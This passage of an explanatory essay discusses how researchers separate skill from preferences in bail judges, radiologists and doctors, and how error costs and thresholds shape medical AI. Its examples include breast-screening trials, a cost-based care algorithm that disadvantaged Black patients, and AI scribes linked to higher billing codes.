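| Race and whether the charge is a felony | 14 (56%) | 8 (32%) |

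When 25 judges take the same test, some may fail by chance, so the correction limits the probability of wrongly failing even one judge to 5 percent. The lowest figure in the last column is the source of the usual summary that at least 20 percent of judges make systematic prediction mistakes. The published article gives the same 20 percent as the 2022 draft, although its abstract refers to "misconduct risk" where the draft refers to the risk of failing to appear.

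The 20 percent figure is a lower bound, because a judge can predict poorly and still pass if some set of aims and private information would account for the decisions. It also covers only the 25 busiest of the 265 judges who heard cases in the sample, five of whom failed. Giving judges more freedom in their aims should only make the test easier to pass, yet more of them failed in the last row than in the first. This is probably because Rambachan redraws the risk bands within each category of defendant, so the comparisons differ slightly from row to row.

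*Measuring Racial Discrimination in Bail Decisions* (Arnold, Dobbie and Hull, 2022) attributes two thirds of the gap in release rates between white and Black defendants in New York City to the disparate impact of judges' decisions rather than to differences in risk. Its measure covers disparate impact "regardless of its source", so it doesn't separate prejudice from mistaken beliefs about risk. Rambachan's test allows for a judge who is harsher on Black defendants out of prejudice, so the judges who fail it have made errors that such prejudice alone cannot explain.

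Judges who failed the test underreacted to differences in risk, treating the safest and riskiest defendants as more alike than they were. All the largest misrankings involved defendants in the two lowest or two highest risk bands, mostly Black defendants. In the middle six bands, every judge's decisions were consistent with accurate beliefs about risk. If judges' aims could depend on a defendant's race and age, one would have to set aside about 31 percent of the median failing judge's decisions for the rest to be consistent with accurate beliefs.

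Rambachan measures underreaction by comparing odds. In one of the draft's examples, two defendants have true risks of 80 and 20 percent, or odds of 4 and 1/4, so the first has 16 times the odds of the second. A judge who believes the risks are 67 and 33 percent sees odds of 2 and 1/2, a ratio of only 4, which is a quarter of the true ratio. A judge who believes the risks are 75 and 43 percent sees odds of 3 and 3/4, also a ratio of 4. Both judges get the same result because the method measures how far apart a judge's beliefs are, not how high they are overall.

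Even with both assumptions, the test cannot distinguish one kind of prediction mistake from a preference. Suppose a judge considers a needless detention and a missed court date equally bad, so that the right threshold is 50 percent, but believes every defendant's odds of missing court are twice their true value. This judge detains anyone whose true risk is above one third. So does a judge with accurate beliefs who considers a missed court date twice as bad as a needless detention. Both rank defendants correctly by risk, so both pass the test. The first judge corresponds to the overconfident driver and the second to the hurried one, except that the first judge's mistake leads to too much caution.

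### Replacing some decisions or all of them

If judges make their mistakes mainly at the extremes of risk, an algorithm could decide those cases and leave the rest to the judges. Rambachan compared this arrangement with the judges' actual decisions under many weightings of needless detention against missed court dates. Some of the outcomes are unknown, so the comparison uses the worst case consistent with the data. For the judges who had failed the test, automating only the extreme-risk cases did no worse than the judges' own decisions under any weighting, and under some it improved worst-case welfare by up to 20 percent.

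Full automation did better than these judges under most weightings, but it brought no improvement or made matters worse when a needless detention was treated as 0.3 to 0.8 times as bad as a missed court date. In the 2022 draft, it lowered worst-case welfare by up to 25 percent under some weightings. That figure rests on unfavourable assumptions about outcomes that nobody observed, so it is not a forecast.

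According to Rambachan, replacing a judge with an algorithm corrects the judge's mispredictions and applies the policymaker's weights instead of the judge's, but loses whatever the judge learned in the courtroom. The overall gain or loss therefore combines a change in aims, an improvement in skill and a loss of skill. In the range where automation did badly, the algorithm released about as many people as the judges did. The judges' aims were probably close to the policymaker's there, so the algorithm had little to correct in the middle bands and lost useful information.

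Selective labels can also bias an algorithm's predictions, because its training data come from defendants whom judges chose to release. *Building Nondiscriminatory Algorithms in Selected Data* (Arnold, Dobbie and Hull, 2025) used the random assignment of New York judges to correct for this. The correction made the algorithm's predictions more accurate and eliminated its discrimination, by the paper's measure.

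### Judge and algorithm at the same release rate

A strict judge will see fewer missed court dates than a lenient one just by releasing fewer people. Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2023), in *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, remove this effect by comparing each judge with an algorithm that releases the same share of defendants. They studied a large mid-Atlantic city where judges see an algorithm's recommendation and may override it. Bail decisions there were meant to prevent new arrests as well as missed court dates, and Angelova and colleagues call both misconduct.

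Suppose the algorithm recommends releasing 80 of 100 defendants, and a judge releases only 70. Angelova and colleagues lower the algorithm's cutoff until it also releases 70, and then compare the misconduct rates of the two released groups. If the judge overrode the algorithm only because they preferred to release fewer people, the rates will match. If the judge assessed defendants' risk differently, the judge's rate will be lower when the judge's predictions were better and higher when the algorithm's were.

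On average, the judges' overrides raised misconduct by 2.4 percentage points, or 15 percent of the average rate. Ninety percent of the judges did worse than the algorithm, and nearly 70 percent did no better than if they had chosen their overrides at random. The 10 percent who did better than the algorithm were spread evenly across the range of release rates, so skill was unrelated to leniency. They resembled their colleagues in age and other demographics, political affiliation and experience, but were much less likely to have worked in law enforcement.

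Skilled judges seem to differ from the others in how they use information unavailable to the algorithm. In a survey, the skilled judges put more weight on mental health, substance abuse and financial resources, while the others put more on demographic factors such as race. The less skilled judges also reacted to irrelevant events. After hearing the case of someone arrested for a serious violent offence while on release, they became much more likely to detain other, low-risk defendants, with no detectable change in misconduct rates. This overreaction is compatible with the underreaction in New York, because a judge can give too little weight to a defendant's record while also giving too much to a recent, alarming case.

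The method still requires an estimate of what detained defendants would have done if released. Angelova and colleagues compare misconduct across judges with different release rates and extend the trend to a judge who releases everybody in a given range of risk. If judges who release 80 percent of a group have a misconduct rate of 10 percent and judges who release 90 percent have a rate of 12 percent, a straight line would give 14 percent at full release, but a curve could give a different figure. Rambachan objects to extrapolating when no judge comes close to releasing everyone, because the result then depends on the shape of the line. Angelova and colleagues got similar results with several shapes, and also when they extended the trend only as far as the most lenient judge and put bounds on the rest.

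Rambachan's bounds avoid the choice of line but give less precise answers. *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels* (2026) faces the same trade-off. When the judge may know more than the records contain, it gives only a range for an algorithm's performance. Getting a single answer requires assuming that, among defendants with the same records, a judge's choice of whom to release was unrelated to their unrecorded risk. That assumption would rule out the skilled judges in Angelova and colleagues' study.

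Matching release rates also holds only one of the judge's aims fixed, the overall willingness to detain. A judge might release a mother with a 30 percent risk of misconduct and detain a childless man with a 20 percent risk, because jailing the mother would harm her children. The algorithm would do the reverse. Both release one person, but the judge's choice carries the higher risk, so it counts as poor prediction in the comparison. Angelova and colleagues looked for signs of such aims by repeating the analysis within groups defined by race, age, education and charge severity, and found similar results. They did not need to decide which aims judges may pursue, because the law in the jurisdiction they studied required judges to consider only the risk of misconduct.

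### What bail is for

That appeal to the law provides a second justification for the exclusion restriction. Rambachan notes that researchers can base the restriction on what ought to affect a judge's decision, even if they doubt that judges actually decide that way. Under this reading, a judge who knowingly favours parents has also failed by the law's standard, but this would be a failure of values that a more accurate risk score would not correct.

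The share of judges who fail the test also depends on which outcomes are counted and how they are weighted. When Rambachan and Ludwig counted any rearrest as equivalent to a missed court date, at least 64 percent of the 25 judges failed, compared with 20 percent for missed court dates alone. When they let judges give separate weights to missed court dates, violent crime and other crime, at least 20 percent failed. Most of the extra failures therefore depended on the assumption that judges should weigh any rearrest as heavily as a missed court date. Under New York law, preventing rearrests was not part of a judge's job, so a judge who ignored that risk was following the law.

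Some critics object to the whole approach. *Judging facts, judging norms* describes courts as using factual predictions about reoffending to make normative judgments about bail, and challenges the assumption that training a system on facts makes it fit to support those judgments. A risk of 30 percent doesn't settle whether the state may jail someone who has not been convicted. On this view, the aims of bail are a political question, and calling a judge mistaken for departing from a risk score assumes an answer to it. The objection has less force when a judge misranks defendants by risk. If missed court dates and needless detention are what matter, misranking is a mistake however the two are weighted.

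People who agree on the aim may still disagree about how to measure it. Rearrest is a poor stand-in for crime because it also depends on where the police are and whom they stop. *Risk scores, label bias, and everything but the kitchen sink* cites evidence that the gap between offending and arrest is not random. An algorithm that predicts arrests well may therefore direct detention towards heavily policed groups, and predicting arrests more accurately would not fix this. Missed court dates are easier to record accurately, which is another advantage of the New York data.

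A 2019 reform changed the conditions under which New York judges can set bail. All the New York cases here predate the reform, and Rambachan and Ludwig leave open how far their results apply to the new system. Late that year the city also began using a new risk assessment, which had taken five years and $2.7 million to develop. A Wall Street Journal article, *Algorithm Helps New York Decide Who Goes Free Before Trial* (2020), describes Judge Hilary Gingold remarking that a defendant had "a perfect score" and releasing him without bail. The tool advises about 200 judges, who still make the decision. It can correct a judge's mistaken estimate of the risk, but a judge who knows the risk and weighs it differently from the law can still detain the defendant.

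## Radiologists who differ in skill and in how cautious they are

A radiologist who checks a chest X-ray for pneumonia can make the same two kinds of mistake as a bail judge. Healthy patients get antibiotics after a false alarm, and sick patients go home untreated after a miss. Some radiologists diagnose pneumonia much more often than others. Researchers have often attributed such differences to preferences, reasoning that a radiologist who worries more about misses will diagnose more patients. Chan, Gentzkow and Yu (2021) tested this theory in *Selection with Variation in Diagnostic Skill* and found that differences in caution could not explain the pattern of diagnoses and misses.

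They used records from the emergency departments of the Veterans Health Administration, which provides health care to former members of the US military. Their main sample had 4,663,840 X-rays, taken between 1999 and 2015 and read by 3,199 radiologists. These departments usually give an X-ray to whichever radiologist is on call, so radiologists who work at the same place and time get a similar mix of cases, as the bail judges in New York do. In the full sample, the patients of different radiologists still differed slightly, but the differences were negligible in 44 of the 104 local units, and the main result was stronger there.

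Chan and colleagues counted a miss when a patient went home without a diagnosis of pneumonia and received one within the next 10 days. Moving a patient from a radiologist at the 10th percentile of diagnosis rates to one at the 90th would raise the chance of a diagnosis from 8.9 to 12.3 percent. Moving a patient from the 10th to the 90th percentile of miss rates would raise the chance of a miss from 0.2 to 1.8 percent. Radiologists who diagnosed more patients also missed more cases, whereas they would have missed fewer if radiologists differed only in caution.

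### Why caution alone cannot explain the misses

Suppose 50 of 1,000 patients have pneumonia, and two equally skilled radiologists rank the patients in the same order of suspicion. One diagnoses pneumonia in the top 80 and misses 4 cases. The other is more cautious and diagnoses it in the top 120. Those 120 include the first 80, so the cautious radiologist misses at most 4 cases. Equally skilled radiologists may disagree about particular X-rays, but the disagreements average out over thousands of patients.

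A radiologist who diagnoses 120 patients and misses 11 must therefore be worse at telling sick patients from healthy ones. Nobody can count the false alarms directly, because after a course of antibiotics it is often impossible to tell whether a patient had pneumonia. But random assignment gives every radiologist the same share of sick patients, so we can calculate the false alarms by subtraction. If 50 patients were sick and the radiologist missed 11, then 39 of the 120 diagnoses were correct and 81 were false alarms.

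| Radiologist | Diagnosed | Caught | Missed | False alarms | Share of sick diagnosed | Share of healthy diagnosed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| More skilled | 80 | 46 | 4 | 34 | 92% | 3.6% |
| Less skilled | 120 | 39 | 11 | 81 | 78% | 8.5% |

The subtraction requires knowing what share of patients were sick. Chan and colleagues estimate 5.1 percent, but without their full model the data allow anything from 1.5 to 7.3 percent. The evidence that skill differs doesn't depend on this figure, because it uses only the diagnosis and miss rates.

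### The skill curve

The last two columns of the table can be plotted on a graph, with the share of healthy patients diagnosed on the horizontal axis and the share of sick patients diagnosed on the vertical axis. A radiologist who diagnoses nobody is at the bottom left, and one who diagnoses everybody is at the top right. As a radiologist becomes more willing to diagnose, their results move from the bottom left to the top right along a curve called the receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve.

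A more skilled radiologist is on a higher curve, because they catch more of the sick patients at any given false alarm rate. How a radiologist weighs missed cases against false alarms determines their point on the curve. If two radiologists differ only in caution, they are on the same curve, so the one with more false alarms also catches more cases. The two radiologists in the table cannot be on the same curve, because the one with more false alarms catches fewer cases.

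The curve starts steep, because the first patients a radiologist diagnoses are the obvious cases, and then flattens. A radiologist who considers a miss as bad as 6.7 false alarms should keep adding diagnoses until catching one more case would bring more than 6.7 false alarms. By the threshold rule, this means diagnosing anyone whose chance of pneumonia is above 1/(1 + 6.7), or 13 percent. Someone who knew the whole curve could therefore use its slope at a radiologist's point to work out how many false alarms that radiologist considers as bad as a miss.

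But the records give only one point for each radiologist. To draw the rest of the curve, Chan and colleagues assume that the state of the patient's lungs and the radiologist's impression of it are both normally distributed, and they measure skill by the correlation between the two. Under this assumption, only one curve passes through each point, so a radiologist's diagnosis and miss rates are enough to estimate both their skill and how bad they consider a miss relative to a false alarm.

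The average correlation was 0.85, ranging from 0.76 at the 10th percentile of radiologists to 0.93 at the 90th. The average radiologist considered a miss 6.71 times as bad as a false alarm, with a range from 5.60 to 7.91. That range corresponds to decision thresholds from about 15 percent down to 11 percent.

Chan and colleagues then simulated what would happen if every radiologist had average skill but still weighed missed diagnoses against false positives in their own way. The variation in diagnosis rates fell by 39 percent and the variation in miss rates by 78 percent. Giving everyone the average weighting instead reduced the variation in diagnosis rates by 29 percent and had no significant effect on the variation in miss rates. The 39 and 29 percent need not add up to 100, because each simulation removes only one of the two differences.

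### When low skill looks like caution

Low skill can also make a radiologist seem more cautious. Suppose both radiologists in the table consider a miss as bad as 6.7 false alarms. The less skilled one sorts the 1,000 patients into three groups:

- 60 who look sick, of whom 30 have pneumonia
- 60 who are hard to judge, of whom 9 have it (15 percent)
- 880 who look healthy, of whom 11 have it (about 1 percent)

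Since 15 percent is above the threshold of 13, the less skilled radiologist diagnoses the first two groups, a total of 120 patients. The more skilled one has no middle group and diagnoses only 80. Their aims are identical, but an observer who saw only these totals might conclude that the less skilled radiologist worries more about misses.

Chan and colleagues describe this as weaker radiologists choosing a lower threshold. Their threshold is a cutoff on how suspicious the X-ray looks, whereas the 13 percent is a probability of pneumonia. A radiologist who knows their impressions are unreliable cannot rule out pneumonia when the X-ray shows only a faint shadow, so for them the probability passes 13 percent on less suspicious X-rays. This holds when misses are much worse than false alarms. If a radiologist could learn almost nothing from an X-ray and the disease was rare enough, the best course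 would be to diagnose nobody.

A guideline that made everyone diagnose at the same rate could therefore do harm. The less skilled radiologist would have to send home 40 of the hard-to-judge patients to get down to 80 diagnoses. This would avoid 34 false alarms but add 6 misses, which together are as bad as 40 false alarms. In Chan and colleagues' simulations, even the best single cutoff for all radiologists made results worse overall. Cutoffs adapted to each radiologist's skill helped slightly. Combining the impressions of two radiologists achieved 35 percent of the improvement possible with perfect diagnosis, though this is an upper limit because two colleagues may make the same mistake.

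These simulations use as their reference standard the weight that the average radiologist gives to missed diagnoses relative to false positives. If the standard were very different, imposing a cutoff could do more good than raising skill. For example, if misses were given no weight, the best policy would be to diagnose no one, and training would not bring radiologists any closer to that.

The estimates of skill and preference also reflect other factors. A radiologist who misjudges their own skill will pick the wrong cutoff, and Chan and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot use the records to distinguish this from an unusual weighting of missed cases against false alarms. The same problem arose with the hurried and overconfident drivers. The skill estimate also includes effort. The more skilled radiologists were older and read more chest X-rays, but they also spent longer on each report.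 If a radiologist misses cases because they rush to finish a shift, this lowers their estimated skill, although the cause is partly what they want.

### Testing the wrong patients for heart attack

Emergency doctors also have to decide whom to test for a heart attack. In *Diagnosing Physician Error*, Mullainathan and Obermeyer (2022) trained an algorithm to predict each patient's risk and looked for cases where doctors' decisions didn't match the predicted risk. They then used the patients' outcomes to check whether the doctors had made a mistake or had used information that the algorithm didn't have.

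They found that doctors tested predictably low-risk patients, who did not benefit, and failed to test predictably high-risk patients, some of whom later suffered serious harm. A general preference for testing, or a payment for each test, could explain the first error but not the second, because either would lead doctors to test high-risk patients too. The two errors together are therefore the same kind of misranking that Rambachan found among bail judges.

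As with the judges, different thresholds for different patients could still explain some of these decisions. For example, a doctor might knowingly not test a patient who is too frail for treatment. But Mullainathan and Obermeyer also found signs of poor judgment. Doctors used too simple a model of risk and gave too much weight to typical heart attack symptoms, such as chest pain. This would produce both errors, since a low-risk patient with chest pain gets a test and a high-risk patient without it may not. Paying doctors less per test would reduce unnecessary testing, but could also lead them to test even fewer high-risk patients.

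### What AI added in breast screening

Most European breast-screening programmes have two radiologists read every mammogram, which finds more cancers but roughly doubles the work. The Swedish MASAI trial tested whether AI could improve on this. Its software scored each mammogram from 1 to 10. Two radiologists read those that scored 10, and only one read the rest. The radiologists could see the score, and the software also marked suspicious areas for them on mammograms that scored 8 or more.

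*Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, January 2026) gives the final results of a trial in which researchers randomly assigned almost 106,000 women to screening with AI or to the usual two readers. Interval cancers are those diagnosed between screenings, or within two years of the last one.

| | With AI | Two readers without AI |
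|---|---|---|
| Share of cancers that screening found | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Share of women without cancer whom screening cleared | 98.5% | 98.5% |
| Interval cancers per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |

The first two rows are good evidence of greater skill. Screening with AI caught more of the cancers at the same false alarm rate, so its point on the graph is directly above the point for screening without AI. A change of threshold couldn't produce this, because catching more cancers by moving along a single curve also causes more false alarms. Ignacio Miranda Gómez, a breast radiologist in Barcelona, also said in *A clinical trial involving more than 100,000 women shows that AI improves* (Science Media Centre Spain, 2026) that the AI helps to tell cases apart and doesn't merely amplify suspicion. But the skill belongs to the software and the radiologists together, and the trial used only one AI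 system and radiologists with moderate to high experience.

It is less certain how much the extra skill helps women. Based on the figures, screening found about 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women with AI and 5.0 without it. The AI group had 1.4 more cancers found at screening but only 0.2 fewer interval cancers per 1,000 women, and the latter difference is small enough to be due to chance. Unless the AI group happened to have more cancers to begin with, most of the additional cancers would, without AI, have come to light after more than two years or never.

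Screening may save a woman's life by finding a cancer early, but it also finds cancers that would never have harmed her, which leads to needless treatment. After the trial's first results in 2023, Nereo Segnan and Antonio Ponti asked whether some of the additional in situ cancers, which have not spread into surrounding tissue, were harmless, according to Springer Medicine. The final results are somewhat reassuring because the AI group found a larger share of invasive cancers but not of in situ ones.

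The size of the gain is still uncertain. Ciurescu, Buciu and colleagues (2026), in *Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography*, combined MASAI with two other prospective trials and estimated that AI raises cancer detection by 13 percent, but the data were compatible with anything from a 17 percent fall to a 55 percent rise. A much larger trial now under way in Britain will invite nearly 700,000 women, according to The Cancer Letter's *NHS launches world’s largest AI-assisted breast cancer screening trial* (2026).

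### Gains that depend on the chosen threshold

The AI in the MASAI trial also reduced the number of readings by 44 percent. This saving depended on a rule that only mammograms with a score of 10 got a second reader. A programme could give a second reader to every mammogram that scored 8 or more, which would save less work and might find more cancers. Greater skill makes it possible to save work without missing more cancers, but the people who run the programme decide how much of the skill to use that way. They also decide how much of it to use to reduce false alarms. Denmark's screening programme in the Copenhagen region found about one more cancer per 1,000 women after it adopted AI, and called back 20.5 percent fewer women for further tests.

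A Scottish study shows more directly how much depends on these choices. In *Prospective evaluation of artificial intelligence integration into breast cancer screening*, de Vries, Lip and colleagues (2026) ran one AI system on the mammograms of 10,889 women in Aberdeen, among whom routine screening had found 106 cancers. The vendor supplied four thresholds, from setting 1, which flags the fewest women, to setting 4, which flags the most. The researchers compared 17 ways of using the software, five of which appear below.

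| Use of the AI | Setting | Cancers found | Women recalled | Readings by people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Extra check after two radiologists | 2 | 11 more | 11.3% more | 6% more |
| Extra check after two radiologists | 1 | 10 more | 9.3% more | 4% more |
| Replaces the second radiologist if it agrees with the first not to recall | 3 | No change | 12.2% fewer | 37% fewer |
| Replaces the second radiologist if it agrees with the first either way | 1 | 1 fewer | 5.8% fewer | 44% fewer |
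| Replaces the second radiologist as in the third row, plus the extra check in the first | 3 and 2 | 11 more | 0.8% fewer | Up to 31% fewer |

The software is equally skilled in every row. The extra check at setting 2 led radiologists to recall 55 more women. Setting 1 would have reduced this to about 45 but missed one of the cancers. A clinic that chose setting 1 to spare women needless recalls would be treating nine needless recalls as worse than one missed cancer. One cancer is too few to estimate this trade-off precisely, but a clinic has to accept some such trade-off whenever it picks a setting. Only the extra check at setting 2 ran live, and de Vries and colleagues simulated the rest, so radiologists might behave differently if they knew the AI was the second reader.

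De Vries and colleagues suggest that each clinic choose according to its priorities, which may be finding more cancers, recalling fewer women or saving work. There is no agreed way to make this choice. Bernstein, Chung and colleagues (2026), in *A novel statistical framework for quantifying risks and benefits of AI automation*, note that it is unclear how to set the threshold below which software clears a mammogram without a radiologist, and they propose a method.

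Even a fixed threshold doesn't always reflect the same preference between missed cancers and false alarms. In *AI performance varies considerably across mammography devices*, a single cutoff flagged 23.5 percent of the mammograms from Siemens machines but only 5.0 percent of those from Philips machines. On the Philips machines, radiologists had found 5.73 cancers per 1,000 women, and the software at this cutoff would have found 3.99, although the difference was not statistically significant. A clinic with Philips machines could seem to care less about missed cancers when it had only trusted a score that means different things on different machines. A threshold reliably reflects how seriously a clinic takes each kind of error only if the scores are calibrated, meaning, for example, that about 13 percent of the women who score 13 percent have cancer.

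### Where to put the error costs

Developers can account for how bad each kind of error is during training or afterwards. *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (Gans, 2026) compares the two approaches. Prediction software learns by reducing a penalty for wrong predictions. A developer who considers a miss 6.7 times as bad as a false alarm can make errors on sick patients count 6.7 times as much in training, then have the software act on any score above one half. Alternatively, the developer can train the software with a penalty that is lowest when it reports its actual probability estimate, then have it act on any probability above 13 percent.

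If learning were free and perfect, the two methods would give the same decisions. Software with a true estimate q and a weight w on sick patients reports

s = wq / (wq + 1 − q).

When w is 6.7, a true estimate of 13 percent becomes a score of 50 percent, so both methods select the same patients. But data are limited, and developers constrain their models to keep them from fitting chance patterns, so changing the penalty also changes what the software learns. Gans shows that under certain conditions, weighting errors by their seriousness during training pulls the software's estimates towards the average, so they distinguish less sharply between patients.

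Suppose 100 patients have a 5 percent risk, another 100 have a 25 percent risk, and a miss is as bad as 4 false alarms, so the threshold for flagging a patient is 20 percent. Software that estimates both risks correctly flags only the second group. This causes 75 false alarms and 5 misses, for a loss equal to 95 false alarms. Software that estimates the risks at 12 and 18 percent flags no one, so it misses 30 cases, for a loss of 120. Lowering the threshold cannot fully correct for such estimates if they no longer rank the patients correctly.

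Gans therefore recommends training the software without weighting errors by how serious they are, wherever people can apply those weights well afterwards. A calibrated predictor also remains useful when priorities change, because a hospital that becomes more worried about misses can lower its threshold without retraining. But the proof covers only outcomes with two possibilities, such as sick or healthy, and it assumes that adding the weights makes sharper distinctions less valuable in training. With a common form of weighted penalty, this assumption can fail if either weight is above 1. The theorem doesn't cover a developer who counts errors on sick patients 6.7 times and errors on healthy ones once, and that developer could even end up with a sharper predictor.

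The case for building in the error costs is that people may use probabilities badly. Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2023), in *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*, found that giving radiologists an AI's predictions did not improve their performance on average. The radiologists gave the predictions too little weight and treated them as independent of what they had seen themselves. Gans shows that a cruder tool with the error costs built in can lead to better decisions if working with a precise probability takes too much attention. But this applies only if users have to use the tool as is. A developer could also train a calibrated predictor and show users a simple recommendation that takes the error costs into account.

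Gans extends the argument to chatbots trained by reinforcement learning from human feedback, which uses human ratings to build one weighting of goals such as helpfulness and harmlessness into the system. This works well if the ratings capture what people want and the weighting suits everyone, but a system trained hard on one weighting serves people with other priorities less well.

Applying error costs after the model makes its predictions also lets an auditor read those costs from the threshold t. A miss counts as (1 − t)/t false alarms, or 6.7 at a threshold of 13 percent. The auditor can assess skill separately by comparing the predicted probabilities with patients' outcomes. Gans similarly argues that fairness rules are easier to inspect, debate and revise when they are separate from the predictor.

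If the error costs are built in, the auditor sees a cutoff of one half, which looks like equal concern for both errors. A patient with a 30 percent risk gets a score of 74 percent, so the software may seem to overestimate disease when it is giving misses more weight. The training code would show the weights, but Gans notes that the restraints on learning make the link between those weights and the final decisions unstable. An auditor without the code would have to infer the error costs from the software's behaviour.

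A developer can hide how it weighs different kinds of error even if that weighting is applied after the model estimates probabilities. It could inflate every probability and keep a threshold that looks moderate. In breast screening, people could detect this from outcomes, because further tests show which recalled women have cancer. It would be harder to detect in pneumonia, because patients with inflated probabilities would get antibiotics, and afterwards nobody could tell how many had been sick.

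## Medical software that serves insurers, hospitals and sponsors

The clinics that set thresholds for breast screening were choosing on behalf of the women they screened. Other medical software serves an insurer, a hospital's billing office or a drug company, whose interests may conflict with the patient's. The harms in five American cases range from one that nobody seems to have wanted to one that a company designed for a paying client. The cases also show how operators respond when somebody points out the harm, which may indicate whether they wanted it.

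### Predicting spending instead of illness

Many US hospitals and insurers run programmes that give patients with complex illnesses extra help, such as dedicated nurses and more appointments. The help is expensive, so they use software to choose the patients. In *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm*, Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues (2019) used the records of 6,079 Black and 43,539 White patients at a large academic hospital to study one widely used product. The hospital automatically put forward patients in the top 3 percent of risk scores for its programme, and asked doctors to consider anyone above the 55th percentile.

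The hospital wanted to find the patients with the greatest health needs, but the software predicted how much each patient's care would cost the following year. Spending was a convenient proxy for need because insurers already record it and sicker people usually cost more. But spending measures the care people receive, and Black patients received less. They cost $1,801 a year less on average than White patients with the same number of chronic illnesses. Obermeyer and colleagues suggest several reasons, including poor transport, distrust of the health system and discrimination by doctors.

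Black patients therefore had to be sicker to get the same score, although the software did not use race as an input. At the cutoff for automatic selection, they had 4.8 chronic illnesses on average, compared with 3.8 for White patients.

A more accurate forecast of spending would not have helped. The forecasts were already about equally accurate for both groups. Suppose two equally ill patients each need $12,000 of care. One receives all of it, while the other receives only $10,000 because they can't take time off work. If the programme accepts anyone with predicted spending above $11,000, it will leave out the second patient even if its forecasts are perfect. Obermeyer and colleagues write that accurate prediction of costs "necessarily means being racially biased on health".

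Changing the prediction target helped when the researchers trained new predictors on the same data by the same method. Black patients made up 14.1 percent of the highest-risk group when the target was total cost, and 26.7 percent when it was the number of active chronic conditions.

The study's best-known figures show a larger change, from 17.7 to 46.5 percent. They come from a simulation that replaced White patients above the cutoff with sicker Black patients from below it until the patients at the margin were equally ill. The simulation used the patients' actual illnesses, which a hospital would have to predict, and it never brought in sicker White patients from below the cutoff. A hospital that changed the target would probably get a result closer to 26.7 percent than to 46.5 percent.

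The operator had little to gain from the bias. A different target would have filled the same number of places with different patients, so the bias mainly benefited the healthier patients who were admitted ahead of sicker ones. Obermeyer and colleagues accept that the programme existed partly to reduce costs, so predicting costs seems reasonable. But such programmes work mainly by preventing emergencies, so even an operator who cared only about money might have done better to predict just the cost of emergency visits and hospital stays.

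When the researchers reported their findings to the developer, Optum, it repeated their analysis and got the same result. According to Nature's *Millions of black people affected by racial bias in health-care algorithms* (2019), Obermeyer then worked with the company without pay, and together they found other variables that reduced the bias by 84 percent. Optum still called the study's conclusion "misleading", because doctors were supposed to use their own judgment as well as the score. That judgment changed little. Black patients made up 19.2 percent of those who enrolled, compared with the 18.3 percent expected if the hospital had picked at random among patients with similar scores.

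Regulators in New York also told the company to stop using the algorithm or rebut the study, according to a report in the AI Incident Database. Optum had already begun checking the findings by then, since the regulators' letter quoted the published study and the checks began before publication. Obermeyer later told the US Senate, in testimony about AI in health care, that such algorithms were poorly designed but had a "laudable goal" (Obermeyer, 2024). The evidence suggests that Optum specified its aim badly. As with Ted's résumé screener, this is a value failure of the software and a competence failure of the people who built it.

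Developers can now find such errors more easily. *Detecting, Characterizing, and Mitigating Implicit and Explicit Racial Biases* describes a method that used a sample of 1,024 patients to identify which of total costs, avoidable costs and chronic conditions was the least biased target.

### Fuller notes or higher bills

An AI scribe listens to a medical appointment and drafts the doctor's notes, and many scribes also suggest billing codes. US doctors bill most outpatient visits at one of several levels of complexity. HLTH (2026) estimates that moving a visit up one level brings in another $10 to $40.

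Bills have risen where hospitals use AI scribes. Trilliant Health's *Increased Outpatient Coding Intensity Following Hospital Adoption of AI-Enabled Scribing* found that six large health systems shifted towards higher billing codes between 2018 and 2024. According to Skila AI, the shift across the six was 12 to 20 percentage points, and at one of them the share of new-patient visits with high-intensity codes rose from 60.5 to 80 percent.

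Scribes may not have caused all of this. In 2021 new coding rules gave more weight to medical decision-making and total time, which let more visits qualify for high codes. Billed severity was also rising before the technology arrived. HCC Buddy's *Coding intensity is climbing where AI documentation landed* cites a federal finding that hospital stays billed to Medicare at the highest severity increased by almost 20 percent from 2014 to 2019. (Medicare is the public insurance programme mainly for people over 65.) GAO, the audit office of the US Congress, says the tools' overall effect on spending is uncertain and their accuracy is hard to verify.

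Trilliant favours the innocent explanation that doctors used to bill for less work than they did. Its researcher Oakes says in TechTarget's *How AI scribes are shifting coding intensity reimbursement* that they may have kept incomplete notes or feared accusations of fraud. Healthcare Brew's *The benefits and hidden costs of AI scribes* gives a similar account from Riverside, a hospital customer of the scribe company Abridge, where doctors often wrote their notes long after an appointment and did not bill for what they had forgotten. On this reading, a scribe corrects a competence failure, and the higher bill is correct.

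The other explanation is that hospitals buy scribes to raise revenue. Awesome Capital's *AI scribes boost physician RVUs* (2026) quotes University of Minnesota researchers, who write that vendors often market scribes as a way to get "higher-intensity billing" and that the organization that adopts one may receive most of the extra spending. According to Digital Health Insights, actuaries at the consulting firm PwC see notes that record more billable severity without a matching increase in the work delivered.

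That pattern fits either explanation, because the care would stay the same under both. The answer also depends on which reference standard applies. If a visit met the rules for a high code all along, the higher bill is correct by those rules. By a standard of total welfare, the patient gets the same treatment while insurers, and eventually the people who pay premiums, pay more for it.

The scribe's corrections would differ under the two explanations. Suppose that among 1,000 visits, doctors would have billed 200 one level too low and 50 one level too high. An accurate scribe corrects both kinds of error, for a net gain of 150 levels, or $3,750 at $25 a level. A scribe tuned for revenue raises the 200 and leaves the 50 alone, for a gain of $5,000. Billing increases in both cases, but an auditor could tell them apart by comparing recordings of visits with the final bills, or by counting how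 often the scribe recommends a lower code than the doctor would have used.

Revenue figures need similar care. Advisory Board (2026) reports a study at the University of California, San Francisco, in which doctors with a scribe brought in about $3,000 more a year. Some of that increase may come from seeing more patients in the time saved on paperwork, rather than from a change in coding.

Hospitals have publicly disputed the problem. The American Hospital Association's *Fact Sheet* (2026) calls the claims about coding "unsubstantiated" and points to ageing patients and to hospitals' legal duty to code correctly. But ageing seems too gradual to explain a shift of 12 points or more in six years. Caroline Pearson, who directs a health-technology institute at the Peterson foundation, told Advisory Board that investors, insurers and hospitals agree in private that scribes increase coding intensity.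 Even if hospitals do agree, they may believe that the new codes are correct.

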